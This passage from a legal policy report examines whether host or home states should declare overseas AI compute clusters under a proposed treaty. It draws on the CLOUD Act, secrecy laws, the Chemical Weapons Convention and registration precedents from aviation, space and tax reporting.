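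The CLOUD Act itself would not produce a declaration, because it covers communications and customer records that investigators want in particular criminal cases, while a register needs a regular report on every cluster. But its test would work well in a reporting law, because it depends on who controls the information, not on the company's nationality. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* notes that China also has laws that compel its companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

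Microsoft accepts that it has to answer to both governments. It assured European customers that its data centers there "aren't on wheels" and are subject to local laws (Microsoft, 2025). In June 2025 it told the French Senate that it could not guarantee that data would stay out of reach of American legal demands, according to Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026).

### How an American court weighs a foreign law

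The CLOUD Act gives a provider a way out if the two countries' laws conflict, but a narrow one. The provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and if obeying would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The judge then weighs, among other things:

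- how much the investigation needs the data
- what interest the foreign government has in keeping it secret
- what penalties the provider would face abroad
- whether investigators could get the data in another way that causes less trouble

The United States has signed two such agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia, and apparently had no others as of late 2026. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* notes that talks with the European Commission began in 2019 and talks with Canada in 2022. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* calls the UK and Australian agreements "relatively easy deals". DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes transatlantic distrust on digital policy that grew during 2026, which may have made an EU agreement harder to reach.

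The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no agreement, so a company facing conflicting American and Gulf laws would have to rely on an older test developed by judges, which also balances the two governments' interests and the hardship for the company. Rizor harshly criticizes such balancing because the factors have no fixed weights, nobody can predict the result, and the judge acts as a "home town referee". By 1989 he could list only four cases in which American courts had held back, and in all of them the United States had little at stake. Most of these were business disputes, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat a reporting order.

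Foreign governments have adapted to the test. In a 1958 case about Swiss secrecy law, the Supreme Court gave a lot of weight to the penalties a company might face abroad. Rizor notes that a number of countries then turned informal rules into formal laws so that American courts would respect them. This was only partly successful, because in 1987 the Supreme Court held that a French secrecy law did not stop American judges from ordering companies to produce evidence.

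If the UAE prohibited the report in the Abu Dhabi example, the last factor on the list could matter most. If the UAE had already declared the cluster to a treaty body, the US government could get the figures from that body, so an American judge would have less reason to force the company to break Emirati law.

### Laws that could forbid a report

Laws against giving information to foreign authorities are older than cloud computing. Ontario restricted the removal of business records from the province in 1947, after an American grand jury demanded documents from more than fifty Canadian companies, as Corcoran describes. The French law from the 1987 case, which dates from 1968, forbids companies in France to give foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information if this would harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. A list of 100,000 AI chips and how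 they connect could well fall under it. However, the law makes an exception for treaties, so a report required by an AI treaty would probably be legal.

The EU's blocking statute, a regulation from 1996, is better known but less relevant. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which have mainly been American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) explains that the EU extended the statute to the Iran sanctions that the United States reinstated in 2018. The statute would prevent a cluster report only if the EU added the American reporting law to the annex. Even then, it would cover an EU subsidiary of an American company but not a branch, which has no legal personality of its own.

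A later case about the same sanctions shows that courts still think much as they did in 1982. A Dutch company had agreed to inspect pipelines in Iran and stopped when the sanctions returned. A Rotterdam court held in April 2020 that the sanctions alone did not excuse the company, according to Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds “force majeure” argument inadmissible*.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is a more serious obstacle. Article 36 bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. An American company running a cluster in Shanghai would need approval before answering BIS if BIS counts as a law enforcement body, which seems likely because it investigates export crimes. It is much less clear whether a treaty body would count.

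Article 36 could also hinder host states. Suppose a Chinese company runs a cluster in Malaysia and keeps the chip inventory on a server in Hangzhou. If Malaysian investigators ask headquarters for the inventory, the company may have to refuse until the Chinese government approves. Malaysia could avoid this by requiring the operator to keep a copy in Malaysia as a condition of its permit.

The law firm Parker Poe warns in *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) that China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and the EU's data protection regulation, GDPR, may also forbid companies to collect the ownership details that the suspended Affiliates Rule requires. GDPR protects only personal data, so it would not cover a count of chips, but it could cover a list of individual shareholders. A treaty that identified the home state by the parent's headquarters would need less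 of this information than one that identified it by ownership.

In the Gulf, the greatest risk probably comes from laws on state secrets. The Emirati criminal code protects defense secrets, which can include economic and industrial information as well as military plans. Saudi Arabia has a separate law on classified information, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Neither law is about computing capacity, so the risk depends largely on what the two governments choose to classify. After the Iranian attacks on data centers, the UAE could plausibly treat a large cluster's exact location or network layout as a defense secret, particularly if the cluster serves its armed forces.

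Saudi Arabia's cybersecurity authority also sets binding rules for operators of critical national infrastructure, including rules on protecting their data. If the authority classed a large cluster as critical, sending a network diagram abroad could be harder than sending a chip count. Before signing the hosting agreement, an American operator in either country would be wise to get written permission to report.

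### A promise not to obstruct

A treaty could deal with all these laws in one clause. Each party would promise not to forbid or hinder a company from giving another party the information the treaty requires for a declaration, or punish it for doing so. France would not have to change its law much, if at all. China would approve such reports in advance, and the UAE would agree that a chip count in a declaration does not reveal a state secret.

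The CLOUD Act agreements already work in a similar way. American law normally bars American providers from giving the content of their customers' messages to foreign governments. Under an agreement, each side lifts these restrictions so that a provider can answer the other government directly without breaking the law at home. Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, calls this "no small matter" for the United States but argues it can serve American interests, for example by keeping American companies competitive.

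Balsillie Papers' *Special Report Canadian Data* (2026) argues that Canada should suspend its talks with the United States, because the United States can already demand Canadian data from American providers, and an agreement would speed this up while removing Canada's chance to review requests. A host state could object to a non-obstruction clause on the same grounds. The clause would be easier to accept if the host received every report about its territory at the same time as the home state, and if the clause covered only the few facts in a declaration. A declaration can give the number of chips without revealing what an Emirati ministry, for example, computes on them.

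The clause should protect the staff who count the chips as well as the company that sends the report, and it should bar the host from punishing them indirectly, such as by refusing to renew a permit. Hosts will want an exception for national security. If each host could decide when the exception applied, it could withhold reports on the clusters that other states most want to know about. It would be better to let the host require encrypted transmission and a secret entry in the register, but not block the report.

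In many countries a treaty doesn't change criminal law until parliament passes an act. An engineer in such a country could still go to prison for a report that the treaty protects. Parties should therefore have to amend their secrecy laws before the first declarations are due. The United States would also have to deal with the confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act, which could stop it from passing reports on.

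The clause also gives no one a right to enter the site, so anyone checking the operator's figures there would still need Emirati consent, either in the treaty or for that visit.

Under general treaty law, a treaty does not bind a non-party without its consent. If the UAE stayed out of the treaty and classified the size of its clusters, its secrecy law would apply in full. The American parent company could still report what staff at its headquarters knew, and the United States could punish the company for refusing. But reporting might expose its employees in Abu Dhabi to prosecution, and the company might decide that a fine at home was the lesser risk.

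The United States could then ask the UAE for a written waiver and make it a condition of further chip exports. It already asked host governments for security assurances under its 2024 data center program. The condition would work best before a cluster is complete, while the host still needs the chips. Malaysia could not use this approach if China were the non-party, because it has no comparable supply to withhold. The inventory in Hangzhou would stay there until the Chinese government approved its release.

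## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for nationals abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) divides duties between a host state and a home state, as an AI treaty would. It came into force in April 1997, and its 193 parties include the United States, China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. The convention bans chemical weapons completely, but it also had to cover factories that make dangerous chemicals for dyes, plastics and pesticides, much as an AI treaty would have to cover clusters that serve ordinary customers.

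The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to punish certain acts by its nationals anywhere in the world. This clause does not cover companies, so it does not prove that a treaty can make a home state answer for what its companies do abroad, although supporters of a nationality rule could cite it for that purpose. It also does not cover declarations, which a separate article makes the responsibility of the state where the plant is located.

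### The three clauses of Article VII(1)

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is the Convention's treaty body. OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note to the parties, quotes the three clauses on whose acts each party has to prohibit, and where:

| Clause | Where | Whose acts | What the party must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | On its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction | Individuals and companies of any nationality | Prohibit the acts and set penalties |
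| (b) | In any place under its control | Anyone's | Not permit the acts |
| (c) | Anywhere | Individuals of its own nationality | Extend the penalties from clause (a) to them |

Clause (a) refers to "natural and legal persons", meaning people and organizations such as companies. Gestri (1991), in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, analyzed a late negotiating draft of these clauses. In Gestri's reading, the places under a state's jurisdiction certainly include ships and aircraft that fly its flag. The draft did not define "control", but the word seemed to refer to places such as occupied territory and military bases abroad.

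Suppose the US parent in the Abu Dhabi example, instead of running a cluster, made nerve gas there through a branch with an American chief chemist. Clause (a) would require the UAE to make this a crime for both the company and the chemist. Clause (c) would require the United States to make it a crime for the chemist, but not for the company. If the laboratory were on an American military base that Emirati officials could not enter, clause (b) would require the United States not to permit it. *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims 2003) argues that this wording requires a government to act, not just to pass a law.

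### Why clause (c) leaves out companies

The Convention was negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and the 1990 draft had no provision on nationals abroad. The chairman of the committee on chemical weapons then consulted the delegations. According to Gestri, the working paper from these consultations recorded general agreement that a state could regulate everyone on its territory. The delegations disagreed about how far they were "able and/or willing" to punish their nationals abroad, and the paper specified that "nationals" meant both individuals and companies. The August 1991 draft contained clause (c), which covered only individuals.

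The negotiators therefore knowingly left companies out. The working paper, as Gestri reports it, records the disagreement but does not explain it, though the phrase "able and/or willing" suggests two reasons.

Some governments were probably unwilling because of their long dispute with the United States over foreign subsidiaries. Gestri lists American embargoes on China, North Korea, Cuba, Rhodesia, Uganda, Iran and the Soviet Union that covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. These embargoes led to cases such as Fruehauf and Sensor, and in 1984 a British minister called such claims "the most persistent source of tension" between Britain and the United States. Gestri found it hard to imagine that states which had protested for decades would write a similar claim into a treaty. Even the United States seemed cautious. At a Senate hearing in 1989, the State Department's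 Reginald Bartholomew appeared to rule out applying American sanctions law abroad to firms that helped other countries get chemical weapons.

Other governments may have been unable to agree to a duty to extend "penal legislation" to companies abroad. Germany and Italy, for instance, did not then hold companies criminally liable. But this obstacle was not very serious, because clause (a) already required penalties for companies at home, and the OPCW later explained that administrative sanctions, such as a regulator's fines, could count as penal legislation.

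Gestri called the omission a gap because a company could do abroad what it could not do at home. Companies controlled by Western nationals in developing countries, particularly India, had reportedly already sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states. Gestri proposed that each party prohibit every company incorporated under its laws from violating the Convention anywhere. The proposal would have covered foreign branches, and Gestri expected no special objections to it.

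Foreign subsidiaries were harder, and Gestri left the question open. There was some precedent outside the United States, since Sweden's 1979 ban on investment in South Africa applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Swedish companies, and Denmark passed a similar law. The objection about American embargoes applies only to subsidiaries, so it does not explain why the negotiators also left out branches. Perhaps they did not want to argue about where to draw the line.

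The final text of 1993 still covers only individuals. Omitting companies matters less for chemical weapons than it seems, because companies act through people. If an American executive orders a foreign subsidiary to make nerve gas, clause (c) requires the United States to have a law under which it can prosecute the executive. A rule that covers only individuals is much less useful for a register of clusters, because the records belong to the company and an individual engineer may know about only one server hall.

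### Imhausen-Chemie and the Rabta plant

The best-known scandal of the period involved Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in the German town of Lahr. In the 1980s it helped Libya build a plant at Rabta that could make poison gas. The company's paperwork described a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. When the American press named the company in January 1989, the German government at first said it had no evidence of wrongdoing. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison for breaking export law and evading taxes.

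That November, Germany amended its law on weapons of war to make it a crime for Germans to help develop or produce chemical weapons abroad, even where local law allowed it. Nine months later, clause (c) appeared in the Geneva draft with much the same rule.

Rabta may have led to clause (c), but that is an inference from the dates. The negotiators almost certainly knew about the affair, since 149 states met in Paris to discuss chemical weapons in January 1989, days after the story broke. But Gestri, writing within months of the new draft, mentions neither Imhausen-Chemie nor Rabta, and uses the companies in India as an example. The German reform is better evidence of what the affair changed.

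The case only partly fits clause (c). Imhausen-Chemie did much of its work in Germany, where it planned the project and shipped equipment under false papers. Clause (a) would cover that work, because the Convention also forbids helping anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons. Clause (c) would cover the German engineers who worked on the plant in Libya.

Those engineers show why a home state's law can matter, because the Libyan government wanted the plant and would never have prosecuted them. Libya did not join the Convention until 2004, nearly seven years after it came into force, and until then clause (a) did not apply on Libyan territory. Gestri regarded such states as the main reason for discussing nationals abroad, since a country that wanted chemical weapons might well not join.

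### Who declares a chemical plant

Article VI covers chemical activities that the Convention allows. It requires each party to submit certain chemicals and plants to verification if they are on its territory or anywhere else under its "jurisdiction or control". The party must make a first declaration within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for it and annual ones after that, and it must let inspectors in.

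The owner's nationality doesn't affect which state must declare a plant. If a German company makes a listed chemical at a plant in Louisiana, the United States declares the plant, not Germany. The German company still appears in the declaration. For plants that handle chemicals on the second of the Convention's three lists, which covers many ingredients for chemical weapons, the detailed rules require the plant's exact address and the name of its owner or operating company.

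Article V, on chemical weapons factories, applies to any that a party "owned or possessed" as well as those in places under its jurisdiction or control. The convention therefore needed separate rules for one state's weapons on another's territory. Article VI has no such wording on ownership, though the drafters could have included it. Even under Article V, the owner must be the state, so a private company's factory abroad would not count as its home state's property.

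BIS, the bureau that proposed the 2024 reports on AI clusters, also collects the American chemical industry's declarations. Its chemical regulations apply to people and facilities in the United States, so an American company does not declare a plant in Germany to BIS. Under the 2024 proposal, however, BIS would have asked the same company about a cluster in its German branch.

When the OPCW checks national laws, it also treats criminal law for nationals abroad separately from the duty to declare chemical plants. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), even a party with no declarable chemical plants on its territory needs a basic set of laws, including one that punishes its nationals for violations abroad. It needs laws on declaring plants only if it has such plants at home. A country whose companies owned chemical plants only abroad would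 therefore need a criminal law that covered its nationals there, but it would have no plants to declare.

A host's declarations can cover expected activities as well as past ones. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) also covers the activities that parties expect at their plants during 2026. An AI treaty could similarly have the host declare planned clusters, using its building permits and the operator's plans.

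### How the United States and Britain wrote their laws

Section 229 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon. Under subsection (c), the law applies to conduct in the United States and to conduct abroad by "a national of the United States". It also applies to attacks on Americans abroad and on US government property anywhere, which goes further than the Convention's clause (c) requires.

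Congress borrowed its definition of "national" from immigration law: a citizen, or a person who owes permanent allegiance to the United States. This fits people much better than companies. Prosecutors could still charge an American company for what it did in the United States, such as planning the production at its California headquarters. If a foreign branch did everything by itself, they would probably have to charge the individuals involved.

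Britain chose to cover companies. Under section 3 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the main bans apply to acts abroad by UK nationals, Scottish partnerships and "bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom". Gestri had proposed almost exactly this five years earlier. In a British version of the Abu Dhabi example, the Act would cover the parent and its branch but not the UAE subsidiary. The 2024 American proposal on clusters made the same distinction between branches and foreign subsidiaries.

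The Act also covers people who work for the government. According to Sims, section 37 came out of a 1995 public consultation in which campaigners insisted that defense scientists, soldiers and politicians should have the same obligations as everyone else. They pointed to similar provisions in Australian and Canadian law. An AI treaty would need a comparable provision for clusters that ministries or armed forces run, since a law that mentions only companies would not cover them.

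Sweden claimed the broadest jurisdiction. The OPCW noted in 1998 that Swedish courts could try a crime against the Convention wherever it happened and whatever the offender's nationality. The same rule would work badly for declarations, because it would make every country responsible for declaring every cluster.

### How many states have such a law

In November 1998, about 18 months after the Convention came into force, only 40 of its 119 parties had told the OPCW what laws they had passed. Only 18 of the laws they submitted applied to nationals abroad, so at most 15% of the parties had demonstrably complied with clause (c).

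Coverage has improved a great deal since then, but progress has nearly stopped. The July 2024 and July 2025 figures come from the 2024 and 2025 editions, respectively, of the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The 2013 figure is from the overview.

| Year | Parties whose law fully covers nationals abroad | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 18 | No figure |
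| 2013 | 122 | No figure |
| 2024 | 131 (68%) | 7 (4%) |
| 2025 | 132 (68%) | 9 (5%) |

In 2025, another 52 parties had reported no such law. The number of parties with a full law rose by only ten in the 12 years after 2013. At that rate, it would take more than 70 years for the remaining 61 parties to adopt one. There seems to be no public count for 2026 yet.

Countries with no chemical weapons law account for only part of the shortfall. In 2025, 150 parties had full criminal penalties for chemical weapons, but 132 had fully extended their law to nationals abroad. Bahrain, for example, reported every measure in the OPCW's main table except the extension to nationals abroad. The Bahamas, where foreign companies often incorporate, reported only that it had set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

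The real figures could be somewhat different. Governments report on themselves, and some contradicted their earlier answers, partly because they had kept poor records of their own laws. In 2025, 136 of the 193 parties answered, and the OPCW generally kept the previous entry for the others. The count also covers only what clause (c) requires, so it doesn't reflect that Britain includes companies.

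For an AI treaty, this slow progress matters most if the treaty relies on many home states. The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days to find and declare their clusters, far less time than most parties took to pass a chemical weapons law. However, American companies run most of the foreign-operated computing capacity that researchers have identified. If the United States and China had good laws from the start, it would do little harm if a country whose companies run no clusters abroad lacked one. It could do more harm if the treaty used place of incorporation to determine a company's home state, because a company could then reincorporate in a country without the law while keeping its operations where they were.

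### Prosecutions and the Van Anraat case

There seems to be no well-known case of a state using a clause (c) law to prosecute one of its nationals for acts abroad. The best-known prosecutions under these laws concern acts at home. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that section 229 did not cover Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on a former friend's car door and mailbox. British prosecutors charged Russian suspects under the Chemical Weapons Act after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Sims describes earlier charges after the discovery of suspected ricin in north London, although later tests found none.

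The laws may have deterred people, and few people make chemical weapons abroad in the first place, so the lack of cases does not prove that the laws are useless. But nobody has really tested how well a home state can gather evidence in an unwilling host state. In 1998 the OPCW noted that discussion of overlapping jurisdiction had focused on a single hypothetical case, in which one of its own inspectors leaked confidential information. An AI treaty body would have the same worry about leaks from its register.

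The case of Frans van Anraat, which is sometimes mentioned in this context, rested on different law. Van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol between 1984 and 1988. The chemical is used in inks and dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States. After his release he fled to Iraq, where he lived until the American invasion in 2003.

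He then returned to the Netherlands, and in December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court then reduced it to 16 and a half. The prosecutors relied on Dutch war crimes law. They could not have used a law implementing the Convention, because the Convention came into force nine years after the last of these sales.

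The case does show that a home state can punish a national for a trade that took place largely abroad. The conviction came 17 years after the last sale. A conviction that late is still worthwhile for a war crime, but the MIRI draft would require a party to update its list of chips at least every 90 days.

### The analogy to AI clusters

Someone who wanted to use clause (c) as a precedent for declaration by the home state could argue as follows:

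1. The Convention obliges states to apply their laws to their nationals abroad.
2. An American company that runs a cluster abroad is a US national, just as an American chemist is.
3. If a treaty can oblige a state to punish what its nationals do abroad, it can also oblige the state to report it.
4. The home state should therefore declare the cluster.

Clause (c) of the Convention requires states to apply their laws to nationals abroad, but only for acts that the Convention prohibits. Making nerve gas is one such act, but a treaty that only required declarations would allow a company to run 100,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi. A cluster that serves ordinary customers is more like a dye factory that uses thiodiglycol, and the Convention covers such factories under Article VI. Clause (c) is a better model for treaties that ban something. If Miotti's draft had a similar clause, it could oblige the United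 States to punish an American researcher who trained a banned AI system in a country that had not joined the treaty.

Clause (c) does not support comparing a company to a chemist, because the negotiators deliberately left companies out. But they let each state decide whether to include them. The British Act shows that a party can cover its own companies without much difficulty, and the nationality principle supports this for branches. An AI treaty could therefore include companies explicitly, but its drafters should expect resistance if they also include subsidiaries, as an ultimate-parent test would.

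The step from punishing to reporting is the weakest part of the argument. A prosecutor can wait for a tip-off and then investigate one case, whereas a government that declares clusters needs correct, current figures for all of them. A reporting duty is also more likely to conflict with the host's law. Clause (c) applies "in conformity with international law", and Gestri cites the British lawyer Ian Brownlie for the view that a state should not force its nationals abroad to break local law. A ban on making nerve gas hardly ever requires that, but a duty to send chip counts from Abu Dhabi to Washington easily could if the UAE treated the counts as a state secret.

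The OPCW reported that some parties had made it a crime to submit false declarations about weapon stockpiles or to refuse inspectors access. If a party extended these offenses to its nationals abroad, its criminal law would help protect the accuracy of another state's declaration.

Even if all of this were wrong, the conclusion would not follow, because clause (c) adds to the host's duties rather than replacing them. In the nerve gas example, the UAE would have to prohibit the laboratory whatever the United States did. The OPCW's 1998 note lists several states that might be involved in a single prosecution, including the state where the crime happened, the state where the accused lives, the accused's state of nationality and the state whose people were harmed. This overlap helps with prosecutions because one state can act if another won't. But if four states declared the same cluster, the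 treaty body would have to work out that all four declarations referred to one cluster.

The table compares what the Convention requires with what a nationality rule for clusters would need. No provision of the Convention combines all three features in the last column.

| | Article VI | Clause (c) | Declaration by the home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must do | Declare plants every year | Punish prohibited acts | Declare clusters regularly |
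| Where | On its territory or under its jurisdiction or control | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Whom its law must bind | Companies and individuals | Individuals | Mainly companies |

The Convention is much better evidence for dividing the work between the host and the home state. The host would declare the cluster and name the operator, as it does for a chemical plant. The home state would make it a crime for its nationals, and ideally its companies, to hide a cluster from the host or give the host false figures. Suppose the American manager of the Abu Dhabi cluster told the Emirati authorities that the cluster had 60,000 chips when it had 100,000. The UAE could prosecute him, and the American law would still apply if he had already flown home to California.

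Article VII(2) also obliges parties to cooperate and give each other legal assistance in carrying out the three clauses. In the manager's case, the United States could send the UAE the parent company's purchase records, and the UAE could send back its inspectors' counts. The OPCW warned that states often help only if the act is a crime in both countries. An AI treaty should therefore require every party to criminalize false cluster reports, with similar penalties.

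This arrangement works only if the host has joined the treaty. If it has not, it does not have to declare anything, and the manager would have no figures to report to Abu Dhabi, falsely or otherwise. The United States could still prosecute Americans who took part in banned training there, if it had a law like the one Germany passed after Rabta. But a rule modeled on clause (c) would not put the cluster in the register, so the treaty would need a separate rule requiring the home state to declare it.

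## When both states declare the same cluster

If a treaty requires the host state to declare every cluster on its soil and the home state to declare every cluster its companies run, both the UAE and the United States will declare the Abu Dhabi cluster. Treaties on satellites and aircraft are meant to avoid such overlaps by having only one state register each object, and international tax rules normally have only one state collect a company's report. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear inspection rules, by contrast, sometimes call for two states to report the same thing.

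When both states declare the same cluster, the treaty body may simply receive two reports of it. It may also count the cluster twice when it adds up the world's computing capacity. If the treaty limits each state's computing capacity, the cluster may count against both states' limits.

When both states report the same cluster, the treaty body can count it once by leaving one report out of the total. If the treaty limited both the capacity on a state's territory and the capacity its companies run anywhere, a single Emirati report naming an American operator would be enough to count 100,000 H100-equivalents against each state's limit.

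### One cluster, two entries

Suppose that clusters in the United States total 300,000 H100-equivalents and that Emirati companies run another 50,000 in the UAE. With the American company's 100,000 in Abu Dhabi, the two countries have 450,000. The United States declares 300,000 at home and 100,000 abroad. The UAE declares its own 50,000 and the same 100,000. The register then adds up to:

(300,000 + 100,000) + (50,000 + 100,000) = 550,000.

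That is 100,000 too many, an error of 22% (100,000 ÷ 450,000).

The world total could be wrong by a similar margin. Richardson and colleagues roughly estimate that American companies' sites abroad hold 22% of the world's computing capacity. If both states declared every one of these sites and nobody noticed, the total would be about 22% too high.

A shared identifier removes the error. Each cluster gets one code, and every report about the cluster has to include it:

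| Identifier | Declared by the United States | Declared by the UAE | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-001 | 300,000 | – | 300,000 |
| AE-001 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| AE-002 | – | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 150,000 | 450,000 |

The host state is the best one to issue the code that identifies the cluster, because it grants the building permit before any chips arrive. The operator would then put the code on its reports to either government.

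The identifier also helps if the two governments disagree about the cluster's size. Suppose the United States reports 104,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi and the UAE reports 98,000. Without an identifier, the register counts the cluster twice and totals 552,000. With one, the total is between 448,000 and 454,000, depending on whose figure is right, and the treaty body knows which cluster to ask about.

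Without identifiers, the treaty body might try to spot duplicates by looking for entries of similar size in the same place. That could make it undercount, because several companies may run similar clusters on one campus. If the United States declared one of them and the UAE declared another, the treaty body might take them for the same cluster and remove 100,000 H100-equivalents that exist from its total.

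An operator could still get two codes for one cluster, for example by registering it once under the parent's name and once under the subsidiary's. Matching chip serial numbers would reveal the duplicate, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. The MIRI draft already asks for serial numbers where available.

### Whose limit the cluster uses up

Now suppose the treaty limits the United States to 380,000 H100-equivalents and the UAE to 120,000. Whether each state complies depends on who is charged for the Abu Dhabi cluster:

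| The cluster counts against | United States (limit 380,000) | UAE (limit 120,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The home state | 400,000, over the limit | 50,000, under |
| The host state | 300,000, under | 150,000, over the limit |
| Both | 400,000, over the limit | 150,000, over the limit |

The results are the same whichever state sends the report. The UAE could report the cluster because its inspectors can enter the building. The cluster would still count toward the American limit because an American company decides what to train there.

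The preliminary US–UAE chip deal already seems to separate the two roles. American firms would reportedly get four-fifths of the chips the UAE may import each year, so their clusters would use up most of an Emirati allowance, even though American exporters have the sales records.

Whether the cluster should count toward the host state's limit or the home state's depends on what the limit is for. If drafters worry that a government might seize the chips in a crisis, they should count the cluster toward the host's limit, because the host can send in its police. If they worry that one country's companies might get too far ahead of everyone else's, they should count it toward the home state's limit.

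States could also deliberately count the same cluster against both states' limits. In 1999, the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe agreed to revise it so that each state would have one ceiling for its own tanks and another for all the tanks on its territory, including those of its allies. An American tank in Germany would have counted against both the American national ceiling and the German territorial one. The revision never came into force, but its double counting was sound because the two ceilings measured different things, and nobody would have added them together to get the total number of tanks in Europe.

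### Satellites and aircraft

The same overlap arises under the 1975 Registration Convention, a UN treaty on space objects. A state is a "launching state" if it launches a satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If the UAE bought a Russian launch from the Baikonur site in Kazakhstan, all three states would qualify. Article II(2) requires them to "jointly determine" which one registers the satellite. That state then gives the UN the satellite's orbit, its general function, and the names of the launching states.

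Under a similar rule for clusters, the UAE and the United States would choose a declaring state before the first chips arrived, and the entry would name both states. The rule would suit unusual arrangements such as Saudi Arabia's proposed hubs, where the extent of foreign authority would vary by agreement.

The main weakness is that the Convention has no default if the states fail to agree, or if a state thinks the rule does not apply to it. In 2003 the Netherlands told the UN that it was not a launching state for two satellites that a Dutch company had taken over in orbit, although it accepted jurisdiction and control over them. Clusters change hands too, so an AI treaty would need a deadline and a default. For example, it could require the host state to declare the cluster if the two states had not agreed within 60 days.

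The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, is stricter. Under Article 18, an aircraft "cannot be validly registered in more than one State", though its registration can move from one state to another. The mark on the fuselage identifies the aircraft to anyone who reads it.

This rule became awkward as more airlines leased planes from abroad. If a leasing company registers a plane in Ireland and an Indian airline flies it, Irish officials are responsible for the safety of a plane they may rarely see. Article 83 *bis*, in force since 1997, lets the state of registry transfer some of its duties, such as certifying that the plane is airworthy and licensing its crew, to the state where the operator has its principal place of business. The plane stays on the Irish register. Other states must recognize the transfer only after they learn of it, directly or through the International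 Civil Aviation Organization.

An AI treaty could divide the work the same way. The UAE would remain the declaring state for the Abu Dhabi cluster and stay responsible for inspections, but it could ask the United States to collect the chip list from the parent company and update it every 90 days. The register would have one entry for the cluster, and the treaty body would know which government to ask about each subject.

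Such an arrangement can break down when the two states fall out. Bermuda had transferred to Russia, under Article 83 *bis*, part of its oversight of Bermuda-registered planes that Russian airlines operated. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bermuda suspended those planes' airworthiness certificates because sanctions had made it impossible to be sure they were safe. Russia then put many foreign-owned planes on its own register while they were still on others, although Article 18 forbids double registration.

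Declaring a cluster only reports a fact, unlike registering a plane, which gives the plane a nationality and makes any second registration invalid. A second declaration may be more accurate than the first, so a treaty that banned second declarations could lose useful information.

### Tax reports and the local fallback

The closest precedent for putting the home state first is a 2015 tax reporting standard from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Under the standard, a multinational group lists its revenue, profits, taxes, employees and tangible assets in each country where it operates in a "country-by-country" report. The standard generally covers groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros. The ultimate parent files the report with its own tax authority, which passes it on to the authorities in the other countries.

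Sometimes this does not work, so the OECD's model law lets a country demand the report directly from a local subsidiary if one of three conditions holds:

1. The parent does not have to file a report in its own state.
2. The two states have a general agreement that allows them to exchange tax information, but no working arrangement for exchanging these reports by the filing deadline.
3. The parent's state has such an arrangement but has suspended the exchange without a valid reason, or persistently fails to send reports, and the local tax authority has told the subsidiary so.

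The OECD also tried to prevent duplicate filings. If a group has several subsidiaries in a country, it can choose one to file for all of them. It can also name a "surrogate" in another country to file in the parent's place. If that country passes the report on properly, subsidiaries elsewhere no longer need to file locally. Countries can require each subsidiary to tell its local tax authority which company will file the group's report, and where.

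This last requirement would take very little effort to meet and would be valuable for clusters. The operator in Abu Dhabi would tell the Emirati authorities that its parent was reporting the cluster in the United States. If the report never arrived, the UAE would know that something had gone wrong and whom to ask.

Under a rule like this, the UAE could already demand a local report, because no American law in force requires the parent to report all of its clusters abroad. This fallback could also help when a state is outside the treaty. A host might also object less to the home state collecting the report if the host normally received it too.

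But the tax rule is too slow and too coarse to copy unchanged. A group has 12 months after the end of its financial year to file, whereas the MIRI draft requires updates at least every 90 days. The tax report also gives only totals for each country, which are enough for a tax inspector deciding whom to audit. A chip inspector needs the address of each cluster, but the report would combine all of a company's clusters in the UAE into one figure.

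### Chemical weapons that belong to another state

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both states to report when one keeps chemical weapons on the other's territory. The first paragraph of OPCW's *Article III* requires each party to declare the location, quantity and a detailed inventory of any chemical weapons it "owns or possesses", wherever they are. A separate clause requires the host to report weapons on its territory that another state owns and possesses and keeps in a place under foreign jurisdiction or control, such as a military base. The Convention has a matching pair of clauses for chemical weapons factories.

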